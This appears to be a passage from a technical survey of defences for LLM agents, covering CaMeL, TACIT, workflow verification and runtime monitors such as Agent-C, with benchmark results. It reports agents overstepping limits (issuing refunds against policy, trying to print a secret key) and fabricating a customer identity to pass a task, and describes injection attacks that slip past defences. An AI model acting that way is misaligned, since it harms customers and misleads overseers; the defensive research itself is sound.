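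The arguments are more exposed than the branches. If an attacker can get the quarantined model to return a different number, the agent cancels a stranger's trip using the right tools in the right order. To prevent this, the interpreter labels `r` as derived from an outside email, and a policy could bar any value with that label from `cancel_reservation`. But that policy would also block every honest request, because those numbers come from outside emails too. A better policy would check that the reservation's owner matches the sender that the mail server recorded. Someone has to devise and write such a rule for each tool.

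Several groups have measured how much this matters, mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. In CaMeL's original results, which Odersky and colleagues reprint, none of 963 attacks succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini. These 2025 figures are now much less informative, because newer models resist the same attacks without added defences. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that 0.2% of 935 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an agent that used GPT-5.2 with no added defence.

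They then tried 108 attacks of a different sort, which leave the user's task alone and pass off the attacker's data as something trustworthy, such as the name of an email's sender:

| Agent, using GPT-5.2 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies, strict mode | 0% |

The second row is the clearest measurement of the attacks that a fixed plan does not stop. In these runs, the attacks left the plan unchanged and got the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. The policies in the third row should have caught more of these attacks. Choi and colleagues traced the failure to a bug in CaMeL's code that a proof about the design would not have revealed. The code dropped the labels whenever the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, so the policies had no labels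 to check.

Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If an untrusted value decides which branch runs, whatever the program computes in that branch counts as untrusted too. Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence.

The newest figures show the same trade-off. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, took 40 of AgentDojo's office tasks, each with one of the benchmark's attacks, and ran them with GPT-5.6-Luna. No attack succeeded, with or without a defence. They then had a model rewrite the attacks to fit the topic of the user's task, to take effect only under some condition, and to change the content of the agent's actions but not its choice of tools. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and one against CaMeL, which completed 27.5%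 of the tasks. PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions, let three through and completed 90% of the tasks. With 40 cases, chance could easily explain the difference between one successful attack and three, but not the much larger difference in completed tasks.

Given these numbers, many developers would choose PromptArmor, and that might be the right choice for an assistant that sorts office email. But its protection depends on a model recognising each attack. CaMeL guarantees the sequence of calls without having to recognise attacks, so its guarantee also holds against new ones, provided that the interpreter works.

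### Workflows that developers draw in advance

CaMeL writes a new program for each request, so it cannot check the program until the request arrives. Many companies, including most of those Pan and colleagues interviewed, instead use predefined workflows, which a developer can check before anyone uses them.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose. The tool extracts the workflow from code written with four popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit) and turns it into a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, tool call, routing decision or human approval, and each edge is a permitted transition between steps.

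Six structural checks then search the graph for mistakes, including dead ends, exits that the agent can't reach, loops that it can't leave, and workflows without any human approval step. A stricter version of the last check takes a list of sensitive tools, deletes every human step from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path avoids human approval, and Agentproof prints that path. The same method would expose the fault in the first draft of the cancellation plan, because the search would still reach the cancellation after every test for flown flights was deleted.

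Agentproof checks rules about order, such as "a human must review every drafted email", by translating each rule into an automaton whose state records what has happened so far. It then searches all combinations of graph node and automaton state. If the graph has $|V|$ nodes and the automaton $|Q|$ states, there are at most $|V| \cdot |Q|$ combinations, and in the experiments there were never more than 24. In one workflow, the search found a path on which no human reviewed the draft. Ten random simulated runs had all missed this path.

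Dantas and colleagues cite this work as finding that 27% of workflows had structural defects and 55% lacked the required human approval. Those percentages represent five and ten workflows out of 18. Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 themselves and put defects in on purpose to test whether the tool would find them, so the figures don't show how often deployed agents have such faults. They add that some of the ten workflows without an approval step probably didn't need one.

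A pass covers the path taken in every run, because the search checks all paths through the graph, whatever the model chooses at each routing decision. The search also includes paths that no real run would take, which can cause false alarms. A pass proves nothing about the text that a model generates inside a node. An agent can follow an approved path and still give the human reviewer a misleading summary, or pass the wrong reservation number to the cancellation tool. Some frameworks also let an agent change its own graph while running, which voids the result. The graph must also be accurate. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name and treats human steps without it as model calls. This mistake is annoying but harmless. The opposite mistake, counting a model step called `human_readable_summary` as an approval, would presumably be worse.

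Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, try to say something about the model steps as well. Each step gets a precondition and a postcondition, much like the tool contracts in *Soteria*, and the proof assistant Lean checks that every precondition follows from what earlier steps have established. For this to mean anything, the model has to do its part, and Wang and colleagues state this as an explicit assumption, which they call *LLMExec*. If $\Pi$ is what holds before step $i$, then

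$$\Pi \models \mathit{pre}_i \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, \Pi' = \mathrm{LLM}(v_i, \Pi):\ \Pi' \models \mathit{post}_i$$

The assumption is that a model that starts step $v_i$ with its precondition satisfied can produce a result $\Pi'$ that satisfies the postcondition. Read literally, "can" covers a model that succeeds in only one attempt out of ten. So the proof establishes that no step relies on information that earlier steps were never supposed to supply, but not that any step will succeed.

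Wang and colleagues tested whether passing this check goes along with better results. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 candidate workflows and write the conditions for each, then picked three that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks, and ran them with five other models:

| Tasks | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.27% solved | 43.47% solved | 14.80 points |
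| 100 questions on AI papers | 36.60% correct | 27.53% correct | 9.07 points |

The average difference is 11.94 points, and it was positive for all five models on both benchmarks, so the check probably picks out better workflows. Wang and colleagues found that the workflows that passed had well-built retry loops and handled context more sensibly, which would help an agent with or without a proof. But with only six workflows per benchmark, one unusually good or bad workflow could shift the average a good deal.

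The benchmarks measure only whether the agent solved the problem. An agent that fixes a bug and deletes somebody's files on the way would get full marks for the bug. The workflows that passed also left about 42% of the software problems unsolved, so a verified workflow can still produce a wrong result. Passing a consistency check was correlated with doing the task well, which is useful to a developer choosing among drafts, but that correlation isn't evidence that the agent's actions were safe.

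### Tasks that do not fit a fixed plan

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often can't know its next step until it has read something. A programmer looking for a bug opens a file because an error message mentioned it. An assistant told to "do what my manager asks in her last email" can't write the program before opening the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan first, calls a one-shot plan "inherently brittle", since tools fail and early results can make later steps pointless. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), developers had so far applied CaMeL-style planning only where the agent has a small, well-defined set of tools and knows their side effects in advance. An airline's booking system has such tools, but an agent on an unfamiliar web page doesn't know in advance what a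 button will do.

One answer is to write more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate an ordinary computer, where the planner has to provide for windows and error messages that it hasn't seen:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that a model's answer decides | 1.9 | 24.2 |

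CaMeL guarantees that an agent's tool calls will follow one of the paths through its program, but this rules out less as more of the program's branches depend on the data. Forty independent branches would allow $2^{40}$ paths, or about a trillion. In the extreme case, the program is a loop that asks the quarantined model which tool to use next and then calls that tool. Every sequence of calls is then a path through the program, so the guarantee still holds but rules nothing out, and the agent is again choosing each step after reading the data. A fixed plan therefore gives little protection for tasks that require many choices to depend on the data.

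Another answer is to let the planner revise the plan. The usual method, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* also recommends, is to show a planning model the results so far and ask for a new plan. If those results include untrusted text, the planner is no longer separated from it. *Kaer* (2026), a design for teams of agents, restricts what the planner receives. The planner starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a subtask fails, and the agent that failed may report only a condition from a finite list that the developers set before deployment. If the list has five conditions, a malicious agent can send the planner only those five messages. For the airline, the list might contain "reservation not found" and "flight records unavailable", but not "the customer says the rules have changed". The drawback is that the planner never learns anything the developers didn't foresee, which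 is nearly everything the assistant with the manager's email needs.

### Fixing the effects instead of the plan

In TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues describe, the agent works in an ordinary loop instead of following a fixed plan. It writes a snippet of Scala 3 code, looks at the result and writes the next snippet. Every snippet has to act through a fixed library of typed functions, and a compiler checks each snippet before it runs.

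The method uses capabilities, which are values that permit some effect, such as a file handle that lets its holder write to a file. Scala's experimental capture checker records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` can use the file `f`. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with a plain arrow, is called pure. It can use no capabilities, so it can't print, write or send anything.

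The library keeps secrets in a container called `Classified`. Code can work on the contents through this operation:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies the function `op` to the hidden value and seals the result in a new container. The plain arrow means that it accepts only pure functions. In one example from Odersky and colleagues, an agent has to summarise a secret contract. In abridged form, the snippet that passes is:

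```
val doc = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
val summary = chat("Summarize:", doc)
println(summary)
```

Here `chat` sends the contract to a separate, trusted model and returns the summary in a `Classified` container. On the user's screen, `println` shows the summary. The agent gets only `Classified(****)`. In another run an agent tried to print a secret key from inside `map`:

```
githubKey.map { key =>
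  println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")
}
```

The compiler rejected this because printing requires a capability. The inner function's type therefore has that capability on its arrow, but `map` accepts only functions whose arrow has none.

The reasoning resembles the proof of noninterference for abstract types. A snippet can compute with the contract, but every result stays in a container that looks the same to the agent whatever is inside, so the agent gets the same output for any two contracts. Odersky and colleagues make an exception for timing and termination, since a pure function can take longer on one contract than on another. To close loopholes that break parametricity, TACIT compiles snippets in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts and reflection, among other things.

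The agent's model is not among the components that TACIT trusts, and Odersky and colleagues assume that it may be cooperating with an attacker. They do trust:

- the Scala compiler, with its capture checker and safe mode
- the library, whose reusable part is about 1,000 lines long
- the runtime that executes the compiled code
- the separate model that reads classified text, if there is one

The library's developers may use unsafe features if they manually vouch for them. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but the argument that safe mode provides everything TACIT needs has not yet been made. The type checker also doesn't cover programs that a snippet starts outside Scala, which are limited only by a list of permitted commands.

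TACIT splits the check into two parts. The developers settle the library and its types once for all agents and tasks. The compiler then has to check each new snippet, because the model writes it during the task, possibly after reading hostile text. Each compilation covers all the values the snippet might handle, but only for that snippet.

In their main safety experiment, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 malicious requests for the secrets, made outright or under some pretext. With the secrets in `Classified` containers, none leaked in 131 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or in 131 with MiniMax M2.5. Without the containers, Sonnet leaked secrets in none of the 120 injection trials but in two of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax leaked them in three of the injection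 trials and eight of the malicious requests. The containers didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with them and 83.3% without, although Odersky and colleagues suspect that time limits partly explain the lower figure.

They also ran AgentDojo's own attacks with the two models from CaMeL's evaluation. One of 963 attacks succeeded with o4-mini and none with Gemini, and the one success is debatable, since the agent booked the right hotel and merely quoted a review that recommended another. The shares of user tasks completed were:

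| Model | Design | Banking | Office | Messaging | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues consider the two designs comparable here, which seems too favorable to both. TACIT with o4-mini completed far fewer of the office and messaging tasks, and CaMeL with Gemini failed at nearly all the travel tasks.

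Writing typed code instead of making tool calls doesn't in itself seem to be much of a burden for agents. On the airline and retail tasks of *$\tau^2$-Bench*, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software problems, MiniMax did slightly worse with TACIT (41.7% against 43.3%). Fewer than 8% of the snippets in the airline and retail tasks needed a second attempt to compile.

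The airline tasks also show what TACIT does not check. The library gives the agent a function `cancelReservation`, which accepts any string as the reservation number and returns the reservation. A snippet that cancels a half-flown trip compiles because the types record which effects the code can have, not whether the airline permits the cancellation. If the agent reads a customer's email as plain text, an instruction hidden there can lead it to write such a snippet. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted text may still influence the agent and that they do not aim to ensure its results are correct.

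A stricter library could rule out the bad snippet. `cancelReservation` could require a value of an abstract type `Cancellable` instead of a string, and only one trusted function could create such values, after checking the flights and the booking time. No snippet could then cancel a reservation without passing this check, whatever the model had read. The value would have to expire quickly, because the customer might board a flight after the check. But the trusted function would have to examine the actual booking each time, so the airline would again be checking every cancellation at run time.

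## The case for checking every action

A check on a concrete instance can use the actual types and values, so it doesn't require a proof that covers every other instance of the template. Some widely used programming languages and verification tools check even ordinary code this way. Runtime monitors do the same for agents by checking each proposed tool call just before it runs.

### Languages and tools that check each use

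When a C++ compiler reads a template, it checks the syntax and any names that do not depend on the missing type, and leaves the rest until a program fills the gap. For example, this template returns the larger of two values:

```
template <typename T>
T larger(T a, T b) { return a < b ? b : a; }
```

The compiler accepts the template `larger` without checking whether `T` has a `<` operator. The call `larger(3, 5)` compiles, but a call with two reservations fails unless somebody has defined `<` for reservations.

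C++20, the 2020 version of the language, added concepts, which let a programmer state what a type must provide. If the first line reads `template <std::totally_ordered T>`, the compiler immediately rejects the call that passes reservations and reports the missing requirement. But it still doesn't check the body against the concept. If someone changes the body to also add the two values, the compiler accepts the template and reports an error only when a program uses it with a type that supports comparison but not addition. An earlier design would have checked the body too, but the C++ standards committee dropped it in 2009.

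A compiler also can't check everything that a concept means. `totally_ordered` is supposed to guarantee that any value is less than, equal to or greater than any other, but the compiler checks only that the operators exist. Floating-point numbers pass, even though "not a number" is not less than, equal to or greater than anything. The false date in the customer's email passed in the same way, because it had the right form.

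ESBMC, a verifier for C and C++ programs, searches all executions of a program up to a fixed number of loop steps. According to Monteiro, Gadelha and Cordeiro (2021), in *Model Checking C++ Programs*, it makes a copy of each template for every concrete type that the program uses, discards the templates, and verifies only the copies. One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows why this is sensible:

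```
template <typename T>
bool qCompare(T a, T b)          { return a > b; }

template <>
bool qCompare(float a, float b)  { return b > a; }
```

The second definition is a special version for floating-point numbers, and it does the opposite of the first. `qCompare(1, 2)` returns false and `qCompare(1.5f, 2.5f)` returns true, so a proof about the general version would be wrong about the floating-point call.

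SPARK is a version of the Ada language for software that needs proofs. An Ada compiler checks the types in a generic body once, but SPARK's prover analyses only the instances. According to the SPARK reference manual, the tools may not report a violation in a generic until they reach an instance. The prover has to show, among other things, that no calculation overflows. Whether `x + 1` overflows depends on the range of the type supplied to the generic, so there may be no single answer for all types.

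All these tools can check every instance before the program runs, because the source code shows which types fill the gaps. An agent's gaps are filled by reservation numbers, dates and customers' messages that nobody knows in advance, so an equivalent check is only possible at run time.

### Checking each output of a compiler

Compilers offer a closer parallel to agents. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a mistake in the translation can mean that what a programmer has proved about the source is not true of the machine code. Proving an industrial compiler correct would be a huge job, and every new version would need a new proof. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation instead. After each run of the compiler, a separate program called a validator tries to prove that the output does the same thing as the source. Nobody then has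 to trust the compiler, so its developers can make it as complicated as they like.

The validator sometimes rejects a correct translation because it can't find the proof. It must also be correct, but it is usually much simpler than what it checks. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, uses this method for one of its hardest steps, assigning variables to processor registers. An unproved program suggests an assignment, which a proved program then checks.

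A monitor could check a language model's tool calls without anyone having to understand the model, much as a translation validator checks a compiler's output without a proof that the compiler is correct. The validator compares the output with the source program, which has an exact meaning. Because a customer's request has no exact meaning, the monitor has to compare the calls with the airline's rules instead. It can establish that the airline permits a cancellation, but not that the customer asked for it.

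### A well-typed template that produced ill-typed code

The strongest evidence against trusting a template's check comes from Haskell, a language known for its strict type system. Its Typed Template Haskell extension lets programs generate code. A quotation, written here as `[| ... |]`, turns a piece of code into a value that a program can store and combine, and a splice, written `$( ... )`, inserts the quoted code into a program. A quotation is therefore a template for code, and it has its own type. For example, `Code (Int -> String)` is the type of code for a function from integers to text.

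Xie, Pickering and colleagues (2022), in *Staging with Class*, show that these types could not be relied on. The trouble comes from type classes, which are Haskell's version of bounded generics. The class `Show` contains every type whose values a program can turn into text with the function `show`, and an instance of the class supplies the version of `show` for one type. The compiler implements a requirement such as `Show a` by passing the function a hidden record, called a dictionary, with the right version inside. Here is a small template that uses `show`:

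```
print1 :: Show a => Code (a -> String)
print1 = [| show |]
```

According to its type, `print1` receives the dictionary when `print1` itself runs. But `print1` only produces code, and it is the produced code that needs the dictionary, one stage later. The main Haskell compiler, GHC, accepted the template anyway. As Pickering, Löh and Wu (2021), in *A Specification for Typed Template Haskell*, point out, the problem appeared only when somebody tried to splice it. GHC kept the source text of the quotation and chose the instances at the place where the programmer used it, which could go wrong in several ways:

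- **A valid use fails.** One template generates code that raises a number to a fixed power, for any numeric type. Splicing it into a function on integers worked. Splicing it into a generic function failed in GHC 9.0.1 with the complaint that no instance was available, although the function's type provided one.
- **Two good templates make a bad one.** Let `printInt` be code that turns an integer into text and `readInt` be code that turns text into an integer. Both have exact types, and running one after the other should strip the spaces around a number. If the quotations don't record which instances they meant, the combined code is just "read, then print". The compiler can no longer tell that the value in between is an integer, and rejects it.
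- **The meaning changes.** If the module that uses a template has different instances from the module that defines it, the spliced code can compile and do something else.

The last of these is the most worrying, because the programmer gets no error message. Xie and colleagues note that it happens only with overlapping instances, where the compiler prefers a more specific version if it finds one, and that such instances are not uncommon in practice.

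Their repair is a new kind of requirement, written `CodeC`:

```
print2 :: CodeC (Show a) => Code (a -> String)
print2 = [| show |]
```

`CodeC (Show a)` means that an instance of `Show a` must be available in the next stage. The compiler now passes `print2` a piece of code that represents the dictionary and splices it into the quotation next to `show`, so the generated code includes its own instance. Under the new rules, the compiler reports a type error at the definition of `print1` and accepts the generic power function. Xie and colleagues proved that any program their type checker accepts produces well-typed code in which each value is available at the stage that needs it.

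This history only partly supports the case for checking instances. GHC's check on the template failed because it ignored part of the instantiation context, and people discovered the mistake by looking at instances. But the repair added the missing part of the context to the template's type, so one check was enough again and there was no need to check every instance. A developer could do something similar for a plan that refers to a tool by name by recording exactly which tool the name stands for. It is much harder to see how a type could describe everything else in a language model's input.

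### A monitor on the cancellation tool

A runtime monitor for the airline would sit between the agent and its tools. Suppose the agent proposes `cancel_reservation("RES123")` for a booking made three days ago, having taken the current date from the customer's misleading email. The monitor then does the following:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs, and reads the tool's name and arguments.
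2. It finds the rules that apply to `cancel_reservation`.
3. It looks up RES123 in the airline's own records and reads the time from the server's clock.
4. It evaluates the rules with these values. The customer has flown no flights, but 72 hours have passed since the booking.
5. It blocks the call and tells the agent why.

The monitor doesn't need to know whether the agent followed a plan, or where it got the date. Write $\sigma$ for the trace so far, $a$ for the proposed call and $P$ for a safety property. The monitor lets the call through only if

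$$\sigma \cdot a \models P$$

where $\sigma \cdot a$ is the trace with the new call added. If the empty trace satisfies $P$, then by induction so does every trace that the agent can produce. Of the four facts that a template's proof leaves open, this argument makes two unnecessary, since it doesn't matter whether the agent executes an instance of the template or whether the values meet their declared bounds. It still relies on the records being accurate, on nothing changing between the check and the action, and on $P$ being the right rule.

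Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions to check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user might later hire or befriend another Bob, so a rule asks for confirmation whenever a transfer goes to someone outside the family. A rule for the airline could look like this:

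```
rule @check_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !unflown_and_recent
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `unflown_and_recent` is an ordinary function that the airline's developers write. Besides stopping the action, a rule can refer it to the user, run a different action, or have the language model reconsider. In tests, AgentSpec's rules caught over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. They added only milliseconds to each step.

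The people who wrote those rules knew which dangers the tests contained. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household tasks, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules missed 29% of the unsafe actions. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used a default set of three AgentSpec rules, against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. It looked for agents that drift from their role or rewrite their own goal, and such agents may never do any of these three things.

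### Blocking a call and finding another

Some rules depend on earlier calls, such as "confirm the customer's identity before showing an order". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C for rules about order. In its language, the flown-flight rule would be roughly:

```
before(cancel_reservation(id = r1), True,
       f: none_flown(id = r2),
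       r1 == r2 && output(f) == true)
```

This means that every cancellation needs an earlier call to `none_flown`, for the same reservation, that returned "true". Agent-C translates it into a logical formula about the trace:

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{call}_t = \mathrm{cancel}(r) \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, t' < t:\ \mathrm{call}_{t'} = \mathrm{none\_flown}(r)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{out}_{t'} = \mathrm{true}$$

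Rules can also use the tools' current data. One retail rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and Agent-C looks up the original method in the shop's records. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted an action that would break this rule when a customer insisted on a refund to a different account, even though its instructions contained the policy.

For each proposed call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call. A language model writes a tool call piece by piece, so with an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty part and have the model write something else. Commercial providers don't expose these probabilities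 in full, so for GPT-5 and Claude it discards the call and prompts the model again. After a fixed number of failures, the agent gets an error message instead of a tool result.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that Agent-C lets through. The proof is short because the algorithm can return a real tool call only by going through the solver. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

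They tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of *$\tau$-bench*. "Utility" here is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Model | Tasks | Conformance, no monitor | Utility, no monitor | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
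| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row, as the theorem predicts, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The main finding is the gain in utility. For GPT-5, Kamath and colleagues report that overall conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. Weighting the rows above by the number of tasks gives a smaller rise in utility, from about 61% to 64%. The small Qwen model gained far more, mostly because it started so low. Most of its unmonitored runs broke a rule, and a run that breaks a rule scores zero regardless of how it ends.

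Letting the model go back and rewrite part of a call also helped. When Qwen3-8B had to start each rejected call over, its utility on the retail tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, while conformance stayed at 100%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as rules for AgentSpec, a baseline that other researchers have also used, including He and colleagues for *Soteria*. With the three Qwen models, AgentSpec reached 84% to 86% conformance on retail tasks and 65% to 79% on airline tasks, and it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Kamath and colleagues attribute such failures to AgentSpec's rule language, which can't refer to the tools' data. Checking every action therefore isn't enough if the check doesn't have access to the facts that the rule depends on.

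### Limits outside the agent

A monitor could be a language model with the policy in its prompt, but Nguyen reports in *VerAct* that having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%. The main causes were confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic mistakes (33.5%), and applying the 24-hour rule requires both reasoning about time and arithmetic. The VerAct system lets the model propose actions and uses conventional software to verify them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it succeeded in 80.1% and violated no constraints, while guardrails that generated code succeeded in 15.4%.

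Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, makes a more general argument in *Agent Safety is a Box*. People use agents because they are flexible and find ways around obstacles, and any safety measure inside the agent has to limit that flexibility. Brooker therefore wants a strict layer outside the agent that controls which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. If this layer allows one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the company knows the most it can lose, whatever the agent has read. Careful prompting still helps the agent succeed, but the limit doesn't depend on the prompt.

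In the product Brooker describes, the agent can send data out of its environment only through a gateway, which applies the policy. His sample policy permits refunds below $500. It checks each call separately, so on its own it would allow a hundred refunds of $499. Enforcing the rule of one refund per order requires a layer that keeps a record of earlier calls or looks them up.

The layer also has to work as intended, which a proof can help establish. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified the software that carries out an agent's actions, using a small framework called PocketFlow. They represent the model as a procedure with no body, so the verifier has to assume that it could return any action of the permitted type. The proof shows that the software enforces the policy for every such action. As with the LIO library, one proof about the checking software covers every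 check it makes. The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified layer. An agent that can also run shell commands on the same computer can bypass that layer.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. The argument has three steps:

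1. The monitor sees one execution, so it has to be possible to judge each execution separately from the others.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If an execution is unacceptable so far, the monitor must stop it, even if later steps might have put things right.
3. If an execution is unacceptable, the monitor must be able to tell after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Examples are a ban on cancelling partly flown trips and a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce the second ban, the monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file yet.

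Noninterference fails the first condition, because it compares two runs. To keep a customer's email from influencing cancellations, a monitor would have to enforce a stricter policy, such as blocking every cancellation after the agent has read an outside email. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may also forbid harmless executions. CaMeL's strict mode, for example, left most ordinary tasks unfinished.

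Liveness properties fail the third condition. If the airline wants every customer to get an answer eventually, no finite trace violates the rule, because the answer might still come. Requiring an answer within ten minutes is a safety property, but a monitor can't meet that requirement by stopping the agent, because the customer still gets no answer. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor attached to the agent can prevent the agent's cancellation, but it can only observe a passenger boarding a plane.

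Agent-C has the same limit. Its language can express "after opening a file, close it", but until the session ends, the solver will always find a continuation that closes the file. If the model ends the session with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the session as an error, but it can't close the file. A monitor that can delay actions and insert its own could hold a refund until the agent also issues the booking cancellation, then release both. Such a monitor can enforce more than safety properties, but someone has to decide what it should do on the agent's behalf.

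Even for safety properties, an agent can easily comply by doing nothing. A monitor that blocks every call enforces every rule in the cancellation policy, but no customer gets a refund. Measuring how much useful work the agent still does after the monitor blocks calls requires experiments.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this on the same 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from *$\tau$-bench*. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. In the second, the same model takes three roles in turn, planning the next step, proposing an action and verifying that action before it runs. The third design adds explicit policy rules to the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the model gets the verifier's reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three attempts in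 a row, the last one runs anyway. Running each task three times with each model and design produced 2,970 episodes.

An audit program then looked for three kinds of violation: changing data before confirming the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, and using made-up names or numbers. A task counted as a safe success if the database ended in the correct state and the audit found no violation.

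| Model | Tasks | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposed calls that broke the policy, but hardly any tasks were completed safely. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). This increase is the "tax" in the paper's title, although part of it comes from the planning step.

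One airline episode shows the verifier working well. A customer says he booked ten hours ago and wants to cancel for a full refund. The agent looks up the booking, which is more than 24 hours old, and decides to process the refund anyway. The verifier rejects this and cites the cancellation policy. The agent then explains the rule to the customer. When he insists, the agent keeps to the date in the records and transfers him to a human, which is the correct result.

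In one episode, a retail customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, the agent completed the task, and the benchmark counted a success. That episode had no verifier, but the one in the third design might not have helped, because it is instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. The audit found made-up or unsupported details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. This is difficult to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%, unless the verifier and the audit checked for different things.

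Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The figures don't really support this, because agents without a verifier had even fewer safe successes. Blocking also did less damage than the title suggests. Across the two designs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes without any rejection or tool error and in 18.7% of those with rejections only, so they failed at most tasks whether or not the verifier rejected an action. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on a single unreplicated study and give it their lowest certainty rating.

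### Why Agent-C's results look so different

Agent-C's utility is nearly the same measure as the safe success rate, and the two were measured on the same tasks. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's utility from 12.0% to 39.3%, while the verifier raised GLM-4-9B's safe success rate from 0.7% to 4.7%. The two models are similar in size, so size can't explain the difference in gains.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the scoring and the simulated customers. Sah and colleagues counted any made-up identifier as a violation, while Kamath and colleagues counted only breaches of the rules they had formalised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers in the Agent-C experiments, but the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B played them in the others, where some tasks may have failed because the customer was confusing. The two sets of percentages therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

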